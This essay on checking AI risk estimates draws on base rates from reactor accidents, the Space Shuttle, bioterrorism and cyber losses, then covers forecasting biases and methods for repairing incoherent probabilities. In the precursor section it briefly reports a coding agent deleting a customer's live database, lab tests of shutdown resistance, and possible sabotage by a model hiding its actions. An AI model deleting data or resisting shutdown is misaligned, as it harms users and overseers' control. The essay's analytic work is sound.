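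One false premise can affect every scenario at once. Suppose all five of the invented developer's teams assume that capability tests reveal what the model can do. The premise has a 2% chance of being false, and if it is, every risk is ten times higher. The chance of at least one severe harm would then be 23% instead of 2.5%. Averaged over both possibilities, that chance rises only to 2.9%, but the chance of two or more harms in the same year nearly triples, from 0.023% to 0.065%. If each team allows for the false premise in its own row and the developer then combines the rows as independent, it will get the chance of at least one harm roughly right but miss most of the increase in the chance of two or more. To get both right, the developer has to enter the premise once, as an event that all five estimates depend on.

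## Comparing the total with historical base rates

The hypothetical developer's five estimates could pass every coherence check and still all be ten times too low. To test for this, the developer has to compare them with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in a defined record. It first turns its total into a prediction about an existing record, then checks whether the record matches.

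A developer's own record is probably too short, since a few years without a severe harm barely distinguish a high risk from a low one. Pooling the records of several developers helps. Suppose ten developers have similar models and safeguards, each runs the same total risk of 2.5% a year, and the harms are independent. The chance that at least one of them contributes to a severe harm in a given year is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. After three years they have 30 developer-years of records, and the chance of no severe harm in that period is 0.975³⁰, or 47%. Neither a clean record nor a single severe harm would therefore be surprising.

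### What a clean record can exclude

One can also start from the record and ask which risks would make it surprising. By convention, analysts exclude any yearly risk *p* that would give a clean record of *n* years less than a 5% chance. The upper limit is then:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 developer-years this gives 9.5% a year, and the quick approximation 3/n gives 10%. The limit doesn't mean that the true risk has a 95% chance of being below 9.5%, because that chance also depends on what one believed before seeing the record.

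Thirty clean developer-years are evidence against a risk of 15%, but they are too few to distinguish 2.5% from 0.1%. Excluding 2.5% would take 119 clean developer-years, or about 12 years for the ten developers together. Showing that each developer's risk is below 1% would take 299 clean developer-years.

Estimates that are too low are much easier to detect. If the developers claimed a risk of 0.01% a year, a single severe harm in 30 developer-years would have had only a 0.3% chance of happening. If they claimed 2.5% a year, it would take three harms to meet the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

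All of this assumes that the ten developers' records are independent. If one group of attackers would use all ten developers' models in the same attack, the ten clean records count as a single three-year record. The upper limit is then 63% a year, which rules out only very high estimates.

### Counting reactor accidents

Nuclear reactors have run long enough to test PRA in this way. Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and by the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000. If the estimate held for all these reactors, one would expect about 0.75 core melts.

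Counts of serious nuclear reactor accidents differ. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts two major accidents in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*: Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts damaged cores at commercial stations, so it adds Three Mile Island in 1979 and treats Fukushima as three accidents because three reactors melted down there. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) adds three partial meltdowns in France and East Germany. *The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) also includes accidents at early reactors such as Enrico Fermi 1 in the United States.

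| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 2 | 18,500 | 9,250 reactor-years |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 15,000 | 3,000 reactor-years |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 reactor-years |
| Lévêque | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 reactor-years |

All four rates are higher than Rasmussen's, but whether they contradict his estimate depends on how core melts are counted. His estimate implies 0.75 expected core melts, which makes the chance of five or more about 0.1%. Counting Fukushima as one event leaves three, and the chance of three or more is 4%. Excluding Chernobyl too, because its design was unlike those Rasmussen's team studied, leaves two, and the chance of two or more is 17%. In the United States, which the study was about, reactors had run for some 4,300 reactor-years with one core melt at a commercial station. The estimate gives a 19%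 chance of at least one, so the US record is consistent with it.

Lower estimates fit the record worse. Wheatley and colleagues point out that a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which some regulators require of new plants, implies 0.15 expected core melts in 15,000 reactor-years and an 86% chance of none. The chance of even three would have been only 1 in 2,000. The world's reactors can't have averaged 1 in 100,000, though the newest ones may achieve it.

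Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the reactor-years in the denominator, which is right for an average rate. But the usual test of whether a run of accidents could be bad luck assumes that the accidents were independent. One tsunami caused all three, so it is safer to count them as one accident in that test. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* drops the independence assumption and uses a moving average. By that method, Fukushima multiplied by ten the estimated risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year.

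There is a decent argument for excluding Chernobyl when the question is about Western reactors, provided that the operating years of reactors of the same design are excluded too. But every accident has some distinguishing feature, so an analyst who excludes each one after learning its cause will end up counting no accidents.

### Why the calculated frequencies were too low

Lévêque considers several explanations for the gap. One is bad luck, which is always possible with so few accidents. Its defenders can cite a 1990 study of the Surry plant in Virginia, where experts gave a 90% range for the core-melt frequency with an upper end of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. But that is one accident per 7,700 reactor-years, so the recorded rate is almost six times the upper end. Lévêque mistakenly converts the upper end to one per 769, which would put the recorded rate inside the range.

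Missing scenarios are a better explanation. Safety studies generally assumed that a plant would get its outside power back within 24 hours, but Fukushima was without it for 11 days. The tsunami also disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a year and they failed independently, the chance of losing 12 together would be about one in a hundred billion.

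Some inputs were also wrong, and checking them against a base rate could have revealed this. A modelling study put the annual chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at Fukushima below 1 in 50,000. Historians have found evidence of six such earthquakes along that coast since 869, or about one every 190 years. The historical rate covers a longer stretch of coast than the Fukushima site, but that can hardly explain a more than 200-fold difference.

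Reactor vendors now claim far lower frequencies. The French company Areva estimated 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ core-damage accidents per reactor-year for its EPR design, or one every 1.4 million reactor-years. Raju tests this figure with Bayes' rule, starting with all accident rates equally likely and updating on the eight accidents. The resulting probability that the true rate is as low as Areva's figure is extremely small. It is still only about 1 in 100 billion if Fukushima is counted as one accident and the calculation allows for safety having improved by a factor of up to 50.

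That last calculation is weaker than it looks. Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than the average rate in Raju's record, so capping the improvement at a factor of 50 nearly assumes that the figure is wrong. None of the reactors that melted was an EPR. Raju's result is therefore better evidence against the method that produced such figures than against the EPR itself. But Areva's claim is nearly impossible to confirm. A fleet of 400 EPRs would have to run for more than 10,000 years without a core melt before the upper limit on the melt frequency fell to the claimed value.

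The difference between estimates of accident frequency matters for policy. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, calculate that 400 reactors would have a major accident every 25 years if the frequency were 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and every 2,500 years if it were 1 in a million.

### The Space Shuttle

Before the Challenger accident in January 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but that record excludes only risks above about 12% per flight, so it could not show which estimate was right.

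Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the kind that helped launch the Shuttle, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the first flights of new designs would bring this to perhaps 1 in 50. Special care with parts and inspection might bring it below 1 in 100, but reaching 1 in 100,000 would take much more.

The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of those flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses was about one in a million under the managers' figure and 39% under the engineers' figure.

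The risk changed over time, which the average doesn't show. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest PRA and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at earlier points in the programme. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. It then fell in steps, mainly after the two accidents had shown engineers what was causing it, and ended at just over a tenth of its initial level. These figures come from a model built with knowledge of what had failed, so they don't show that PRA would have found the problem in advance. PRAs from about a dozen years after the first launch still put the risk many times lower than the later reconstruction did, largely because they neglected human causes of failure.

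New rockets generally fail more often in their early flights than probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) predicts. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that analysts typically model a mature vehicle, after tests and flights have removed many of its early faults. An estimate for a new AI model may have the same bias if it assumes that filters and monitoring already work as well as they will after a year of corrections.

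### Learning from near misses

Accidents alone are often too few to show whether a risk has changed. Rose and Sweeting put the rate of core melts at one per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the nuclear industry had learned from past accidents. Wheatley and colleagues, who also counted near misses, estimate that the US rate fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island.

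The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects near misses through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the Commission set up the programme in summer 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, to assess the risk from all operating US plants together. A precursor is an event that did not damage the core but would have if more had gone wrong. For example, the tsunami that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, a few miles away, but one of Daini's four outside power lines survived and the staff kept control.

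For each event, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given what had already failed. If a safety system was out of order for a time but nothing started an accident, they calculate how much that raised the chance of core damage. The usual threshold for a precursor is one in a million. According to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plant operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24, nine of which were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection.

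Adding up the conditional probabilities gives an estimate of how many accidents one would expect from such a record. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years include one near miss with a 3% chance of core damage, two with 0.5% and ten with 0.01%:

3% + 2 × 0.5% + 10 × 0.01% = 4.1%

Dividing by 1,000 gives 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or about 1 in 24,000, from a record with no accidents. If the estimate in the plants' PRAs is 1 in 100,000, it looks too low by a factor of four. This result depends heavily on the worst near misses, though. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk Hunter reports.

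For US reactors since 1980, Wheatley and colleagues get about 0.6 in 10,000, which they regard as supporting the PRA figures now in use. One of them works at a Swiss nuclear plant. They acknowledge that their method may miss very rare disasters beyond what the plants were designed for. They also acknowledge that its conditional probabilities come largely from PRA models, so an error in those models could affect both their estimate and the PRA figures they compare it with.

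Precursors can still show what a model leaves out, and few other records give such direct evidence for the size of a leak term. Of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010, 30% were events that the Commission's models did not include. If the same share of core damage came from events outside the models, its true frequency would be about 1.4 times the modelled one.

### Biological attacks

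The most serious recent biological attack in the United States took place in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which uses the attack as the historical analogue for an AI scenario, reports that it killed five people and infected 17 others. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the FBI eventually concluded that a government researcher with access to secure laboratories was solely responsible. World Politics Review's *The Threat of Bioterrorism, Real and Imagined* counts those five deaths as the only ones from bioterrorism in the United States since 1900. In Japan, the Aum Shinrikyo cult sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 and killed nobody.

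*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the modern base rate of successful sophisticated attacks at effectively zero, but the risk could still be considerable. If no individual or small group has deliberately started an epidemic in 50 years, the upper limit on the probability of such an epidemic is 5.8% a year.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates the risk of bioterrorist attacks that use a virus. Its model starts with how many people could make a suitable virus. It then estimates how many of them would be stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic and how many people would die. Where there was no direct precedent, Righetti used case studies, records from other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

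| Yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack | Righetti | Median of 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| AI passes two capability thresholds | 1.0% | 0.6% |

One threshold is that AI enables another 10% of science and technology graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and the other is that it helps produce satisfactory attack plans. The estimates assume no new safeguards. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%.

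The chance of fifty years without such an epidemic would be 93% if the yearly risk were 0.15% and 61% if it were 1.0%. The record is consistent with both, so we can't tell from it which is closer to the truth. Nearly all the information in the estimates therefore comes from the judgments about separate steps.

The figures can still help check other estimates. The invented developer puts its pathogen risk at 0.2% a year. If ten similar developers do the same, their estimates together imply a risk of up to 2.0% a year, while Righetti's thresholds add only 0.85 percentage points for the whole world. The gap might come from attacks by states, non-contagious agents such as anthrax, or several developers counting the same attack. If none of these explains it, the biology teams either are more pessimistic than Righetti or have not accounted for how many developers share the risk. Righetti's range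 is wide enough that greater pessimism would be defensible.

### Fitting modelled cyber losses into measured ones

Cyberattacks leave a much fuller record, and analysts can correct a wrong estimate against breach reports and similar data, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out. Quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, including SaferAI's, start from a baseline without AI, which analysts can check without making any assumptions about AI. That baseline covers only some cyberattacks, so its modelled losses should not exceed the total losses measured before attackers had capable AI models.

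Suppose a model has nine scenarios, each with a baseline loss of about $10 billion a year. Each one looks plausible to the team that built the model. Together, their losses add up to about $90 billion a year, but measured losses from all attacks of these kinds average $30 billion a year.

Underreporting could explain part of the gap. Victims often don't disclose their losses, and if half of all losses go unreported, the true average is $60 billion. The record may also be too short to include the worst attacks. An attack that costs $1 trillion and happens on average once in 50 years adds $20 billion to the expected yearly loss, but there is an 82% chance that a ten-year record doesn't include one. Both corrections together raise the historical estimate to $80 billion. The model is still $10 billion too high, and the modeller has to defend both assumptions to narrow the gap that far.

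An error in the baseline carries over to the AI estimate. If AI raises losses by 50%, the added harm is $45 billion on a baseline of $90 billion but $15 billion on a baseline of $30 billion. The total can pass the check even when individual scenarios are wrong, because one that is too high can offset another that is too low. Comparing the number of attacks and the cost per attack separately makes such errors less likely to go unnoticed.

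### AI incidents as precursors

Severe AI harms are rare enough that near misses would be useful here too. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, but the customer recovered the data. In the database example from the start, staff fail to restore lost data 5% of the time, so at that rate this incident counts as 0.05 of a permanent loss.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. This looks like a precursor of the invented developer's scenario B, a major cyberattack. Someone would have to judge how likely such a campaign was to cause severe harm, given how far it got. If that probability were 1%, the campaign would add 0.01 expected attacks, as many as the invented developer expects from its own models in a year. But the 1% is a guess,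 and there is nothing like a plant model to calculate it from.

An incident from 2025 or 2026 can serve as a precursor if it happened in real use, began the same way as a listed scenario, and left a clear record of which safeguards held. Shutdown resistance in a laboratory test does not qualify, because the testers arranged the situation. Such tests are better evidence for the later branches of an event tree, which cover what a model does once it is in that situation.

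To get a rate, the analyst also needs to know how much use produced the incidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows how many reactor-years its reports cover, and it receives many reports of trivial events because operators have to file them. Lists of AI incidents depend more on what journalists notice and what developers choose to publish. The count could rise because AI has become more dangerous, because people use it more, or because incidents get more attention.

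### Objections to base rates

Critics of base rates often object that the analyst can pick the reference class, the set of past events to count. If the 2001 letters are the only fatal biological attack in the United States since 1901, the rate is 0.8% a year over 125 years, 2% over the last 50 and 4% since 2001. The last figure is biased because its period starts in the year of the attack, but the other two are reasonable. Analysts can address this by choosing the periods before looking at the events, calculating the rate for several classes and checking whether the conclusion changes. Raju's case against the reactor vendors holds under every count tried, but the case against Rasmussen's estimate depends on which count is used.

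A more serious problem for AI is that the past may no longer be relevant. Carpenter and colleagues describe a worry, raised by the writer Holden Karnofsky, that few people have had both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one. If AI gives the skill to people who already have the wish, the rarity of past attacks is weak evidence about the future. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that such work requires hands-on experience. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that this is possible, but estimating a success rate would also require knowing how many others tried and failed.

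Missing reports make a clean record weaker evidence. If investigators would recognise AI's part in only half of severe harms, the upper limit from 30 clean developer-years doubles from 9.5% to 19%. The detection rate is uncertain, and it might be very low for sabotage by a model that hides what it is doing.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that experts can refine estimates of unprecedented harms, but no one can validate them against attacks that have never happened. This is true of the whole chain of events, but less so of its parts. Righetti defines one threshold by the result of a randomised trial, so researchers can measure that step directly. For other parts, such as how many people would attempt an attack, other kinds of terrorism provide at least a loosely comparable record.

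Humanity's survival so far can't be treated as ordinary evidence that extinction is unlikely, because no one would be left to observe an extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom made this point about the collider analysis. For cosmic disasters, they avoided the problem by using how late the Earth formed compared with other planets, but nothing similar is available for AI. The objection doesn't apply to harms that leave witnesses, which include most cyberattacks, thefts of model weights and smaller losses of control. These can serve as precursors for estimating the worst case. However, histories with many close calls are also more likely to have ended in extinction, so survivors may see fewer close calls than the true risk would produce on average.

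### Adjusting a base rate openly

None of these objections justifies ignoring the record. If conditions have changed, the analyst can state by how much and recalculate. Raju derives a simple rule for applying one region's accident record to another. If the risk is κ times as high under the new conditions, the analyst keeps the old events and divides the old years by κ:

rate = (old events + new events) / (old years / κ + new years)

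If AI has made an epidemic attack seven times as likely, roughly the increase in Righetti's estimates, then fifty years without one count as only about seven years under present conditions. The upper limit rises from 5.8% to 34% a year. If AI has only doubled the risk, the limit is 11%. The disagreement is then about how much AI has multiplied the risk.

The invented developer's cyber team could check its 1.0% in the same way, with each adjustment on its own line:

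1. Three attacks in the past 20 years caused enough damage to count as severe, which is 15% a year.
2. The team thinks AI raises the rate by half, which adds 7.5 percentage points.
3. It thinks its own models would be responsible for a tenth of the added attacks, which gives 0.75%.

This is close to the team's estimate if "contribute" means that the attack would not have happened without the model. If the increase in step 2 is anywhere from 20% to 100%, the result is between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the original 1.0% is well inside that range. If the result had been 0.01% or 20%, the team would have known which line to check first.

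A clean record can also change the total without replacing it. Lévêque argues for using observations and models together, and a standard way to do this is to treat the estimate as a small record of its own. The developer might decide that the evidence behind its 2.5% is equivalent to one event in 40 developer-years. Adding 30 developer-years without an event makes it one in 70, or 1.4%. If the evidence is instead equivalent to four events in 160 developer-years, the new figure is four in 190, or 2.1%. The developer should decide how much weight to give the evidence before looking at the record, because choosing afterwards would allow almost any answer between zero and 2.5%.

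## Why separately made estimates fail to add up, and how to repair them

Five careful teams can use the same definitions and historical records and still produce conflicting estimates, partly because people give the same event different probabilities depending on how it is described or divided up. One of the first experiments on this effect used a fault tree.

### The missing branches of a fault tree

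In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start was due to each cause in a fault tree. One group saw a tree with six named causes, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition system, and a branch for "all other problems". They gave 8% to "other". Two further groups saw the same tree with three named causes removed, so they should have added the failures due to those causes to "other".

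Most of them did not. When the tree omitted the starter, the ignition and vandalism, "other" should have risen to 47%, but people gave it 14%. When it omitted the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, "other" should have risen to 61%, but people gave it 23%. They spread the rest over the branches still shown. Mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did little better. They gave causes outside the battery, fuel system and engine a total of 22% when the tree lumped those causes together, and 44% when it listed them separately.

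A team that estimates the leak term at the end of a list of AI scenarios is doing the same task, and its estimate will probably be too low.

### How descriptions change a probability

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an explanation. People judge descriptions of events, they argued, and each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

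P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If somebody splits A into two exclusive parts, A₁ and A₂, the parts together have at least as much support as the whole:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts of an event reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid. Suppose "a major cyberattack" has a support of 1 and "no such attack" has 99, which gives the attack a probability of 1%. Judged separately, "an attack on a power grid" might have a support of 0.8 and "an attack on anything else" 0.7. Against the same 99, these give 0.8% and 0.7%, so the split raises the total from 1% to 1.5%.

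In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated on average that 58% of US deaths were from natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32% and the separate ones added up to 53%. The true share of unnatural deaths was roughly 7%, so splitting the categories made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the one for unnatural causes less accurate. AI catastrophes loosely resemble unnatural deaths, since both are rare and easy to picture.

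*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports a related effect called partition dependence. When people divide 100% among a list of categories, they seem to start from equal shares and adjust too little. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect, but even leading specialists in decision analysis showed it.

In the invented developer's corrected list, pathogen attacks make up 8% of the summed risk. Suppose an expert believes that figure but gives a fifth of the weight to an equal split among the listed categories. The expert would give pathogens 13% if asked to divide severe AI harms among three categories, but 8.4% if asked to divide them among ten. A developer can check for this effect by giving two groups of experts lists of different lengths.

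Adding detail to a scenario can also raise its estimated probability when it ought to lower it. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group, mostly professional analysts, how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be broken off. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break with an invasion, although the second event is a special case of the first. This error, called the conjunction fallacy, occurs here because the invasion supplies a reason for the break and so makes the story easier to believe. Each analyst saw only one of the questions, just as each team at a developer writes only some of the scenarios.

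These biases don't all distort estimates in the same direction. Asking about scenarios separately, dividing them finely and describing them vividly make the listed scenarios look too likely. Forgotten scenarios and a small "other" row make the total too low, and so do long chains of stages if people update too little from one stage to the next. People also tend to give a low answer when asked directly about the total, since nobody has listed the parts. A developer's summed scenarios will therefore probably exceed its direct estimate of the total, but the difference doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

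### Causes and totals in a forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a real set of estimates to check. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar published the superforecasters' medians for individual causes beside their medians for the total, which was a separate question.

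| Risk by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| **Sum of the causes** | **8.0%** | **0.47%** |
| **Total, asked separately** | **9.05%** | **1%** |

Both totals are higher than the sums, the opposite of what support theory predicts. The superforecasters may have had other causes in mind. If so, unlisted causes make up more than half of their estimated extinction risk, which is a large leak term. The pathogen figures also come from a post-tournament survey that not everybody answered.

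A third explanation needs no inconsistency at all, because group medians need not add even when every member of the group is coherent. Suppose three forecasters each worry mainly about a different cause, and no two of the causes can both happen:

| | Cause X | Cause Y | Cause Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 3.2% |
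| **Median** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** | **3.2%** |

The medians for the causes add up to 0.3%, less than a tenth of the median total. The sum can also be too high. If each forecaster gave 1% to two causes and 0.1% to the third, and the low cause was different for each forecaster, the medians would add up to 3% even though every forecaster's total was 2.1%. The means for the causes do add up to the mean total, but a few very high answers can dominate them.

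Geometric means don't add either, though here they give a similar ratio of AI risk to total risk. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves out answers of zero and puts the geometric mean for yearly AI extinction risk at about 40% of the geometric mean for the total. The medians above give 38%.

Comparing each person's own answers settles the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* does this with a newer survey, run in May and June 2026. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. The Institute divided each expert's first figure by their second, and the median share was 67%, which happens to equal the ratio of the two medians (10/15). If AI advances slowly, the median share is only about 30%.

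Some of the experts explained their high shares by saying that AI will play a part in almost every kind of catastrophe. That makes the rows overlap, since a nuclear war that began with an AI error would count under both "AI" and "nuclear weapons".

A survey after the 2022 tournament also allows a check using the law of total probability. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, and 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. Anyone who holds both views can consistently give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5% (0.225 / 1). The figures are medians, and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently, so this doesn't prove that any forecaster was inconsistent. An interviewer could quickly ask each forecaster whether their own estimates fit together.

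Checking for coherence can't show which of the two groups in the tournament is right. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and of extinction at 6%, compared with 9% and 1% for the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

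High estimates add up quickly when the list of risks is longer. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave each of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even with practical mitigations, and five of them more than 10%. Taken at face value, these estimates imply more than 1.45 expected catastrophes and, if the risks are independent, a chance above 77% of at least one. The categories overlap, so the estimates probably imply lower figures than these. Partition dependence may also have raised the estimates for the smaller risks. Asking the same experts for a single probability that at least one of the 24 causes catastrophic harm would be useful.

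### Measuring incoherence

Suppose one team estimates a 1% chance that a severe AI-assisted cyberattack will happen this year and that the first one will hit a power grid. A second team estimates a 1% chance that such an attack will happen this year and that the first one will hit something else. A third team estimates a 1.2% chance of any such attack this year. The first two events can't both happen, and together they cover every case in the third, so the third estimate should be 2%.

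One measure of the conflict is the sure profit from de Finetti's betting argument, which at these prices is $0.80 on three $100 tickets. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, divide this profit by the total stake to compare sets of different sizes. The total stake here is $300, so the sure profit is about 0.27 cents per dollar.

Another measure is the distance to the nearest coherent set. The three figures agree if the developer lowers each of the first two by 0.27 percentage points and raises the third by 0.27, and they can't be made to agree with changes that are all smaller than 0.27 points. Andrews and Sarkar use a standard result to show that the two measures are always equal if distance means the largest change to any single estimate. A computer can find the value with a linear program, even for a long list of events. Adding questions to a list can raise the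 measured incoherence but never lower it, so an analyst shouldn't compare a list of five estimates with a list of fifty.

### Finding the nearest coherent set

The philosopher and psychologist Daniel Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi turned this idea of distance into a method of repair, the coherent approximation principle. It has four steps:

1. Collect every estimate from every judge, including estimates for combinations such as "A or B".
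2. Write down how the events are logically related.
3. Among all coherent sets of probabilities for those events, find the one with the smallest sum of squared changes.
4. Use that set in place of the original estimates.

In the cyberattack example, let the repaired figures be *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, in per cent. The method minimises:

(a − 1)² + (b − 1)² + (a + b − 1.2)²

The first two events play the same role, so *a* = *b*. Setting the derivative to zero gives 12a = 8.8, or *a* = 0.73. The repaired estimates are 0.73%, 0.73% and 1.47%.

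*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) explains that the nearest coherent forecast scores better than the incoherent one no matter which events happen, as long as the distance between forecasts is measured in a way that matches the scoring rule. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A lower score is better.

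For rare events, though, the guaranteed gain can be tiny. The squared errors for the three cyber estimates fall by 0.00002 in total, whether or not there is an attack. The guarantee also applies only to the total error, not to each estimate. If the true figures are 0.6%, 0.6% and 1.2%, the repair has made the first two estimates more accurate and the third less accurate.

Minimizing squared changes has a worse defect when harms are rare. Suppose the estimates are 0.1% for a pathogen attack, 1.9% for a cyberattack without a pathogen attack, and 1.4% for either. The least-squares repair changes them to 0%, 1.65% and 1.65%. It reduces the pathogen risk to zero because a reduction of 0.1 percentage points counts as small, even when that is the entire risk.

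Hess and Levine also discuss a distance from information theory, the binary Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for small probabilities responds mainly to ratios. In this case it gives 0.08%, 1.59% and 1.67%, which seems far more sensible. For the two cyber estimates of 1%, it gives 0.77%, 0.77% and 1.55%, while Hess and Levine's reversed version of the formula gives 0.80%, 0.80% and 1.60%. The reversed version is the best fit if each figure is a frequency from an equally long record. The repaired total ranges from 1.47% to 1.60%, depending on the distance used.

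### Large panels and uneven judges

Averaging is the usual way to combine experts, but it can create incoherence when they answer different questions. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with three judges:

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 75% | 60% | – | 67.5% |
| Q | 20% | – | 0% | 10% |
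| P and Q | – | 40% | 0% | 20% |

Each judge's estimates are coherent, but the averages make "P and Q" twice as likely as Q, which is impossible. The coherent approximation sets both to 15% and leaves P unchanged. This method suits AI risk assessment, where a virologist may have no estimate to give about power grids.

The method is hard to compute for long lists. Thirty yes-or-no events have more than a billion possible combinations, and a full solution may need a probability for each. Predd and colleagues avoid this by enforcing coherence locally. They group each combined event with its parts, repair these small groups one at a time, and repeat until the figures settle. Contradictions that involve many groups at once can remain, but the Brier score never gets worse between rounds. Processing 1,598 distinct events took about ten seconds, compared with several hours for an earlier method.

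They tested the method on five sets of human forecasts about share prices, the economy, basketball and local housing. In the share-price set, 47 business students had an average Brier score of 0.309. Repairing each student's answers separately improved this to 0.273, and repairing the whole panel together improved it to 0.245, compared with 0.286 for plain averaging. In the other four sets, joint repair beat plain averaging by about 3% to 7%.

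These gains are less impressive than they sound, because answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The students' raw forecasts were worse than that, and the repaired ones were barely better. Predd and colleagues also measured how much higher the forecasts were for events that happened than for events that didn't. By that measure, repairing the whole panel together did worse than repairing each person separately in four of the five sets.

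Analysts can also give some estimates more weight than others. If the third cyber team has much better data, and the developer counts the squared change to its estimate ten times, the repaired total is 1.24% instead of 1.47%. When nobody knows whose data are better, analysts can set the weights by asking each judge some logically related questions and giving less weight to judges whose own answers conflict. If one judge says 1% and another says 3%, and the second gets a quarter of the total weight for being less coherent, the pooled estimate is 1.5%.

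Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) applied this kind of weighting to nearly half a million estimates from some 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election, and found that it improved the pooled forecasts. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) repaired each person's answers and then weighted them by coherence. In their two studies, the resulting average was up to 30% more accurate than a plain one.

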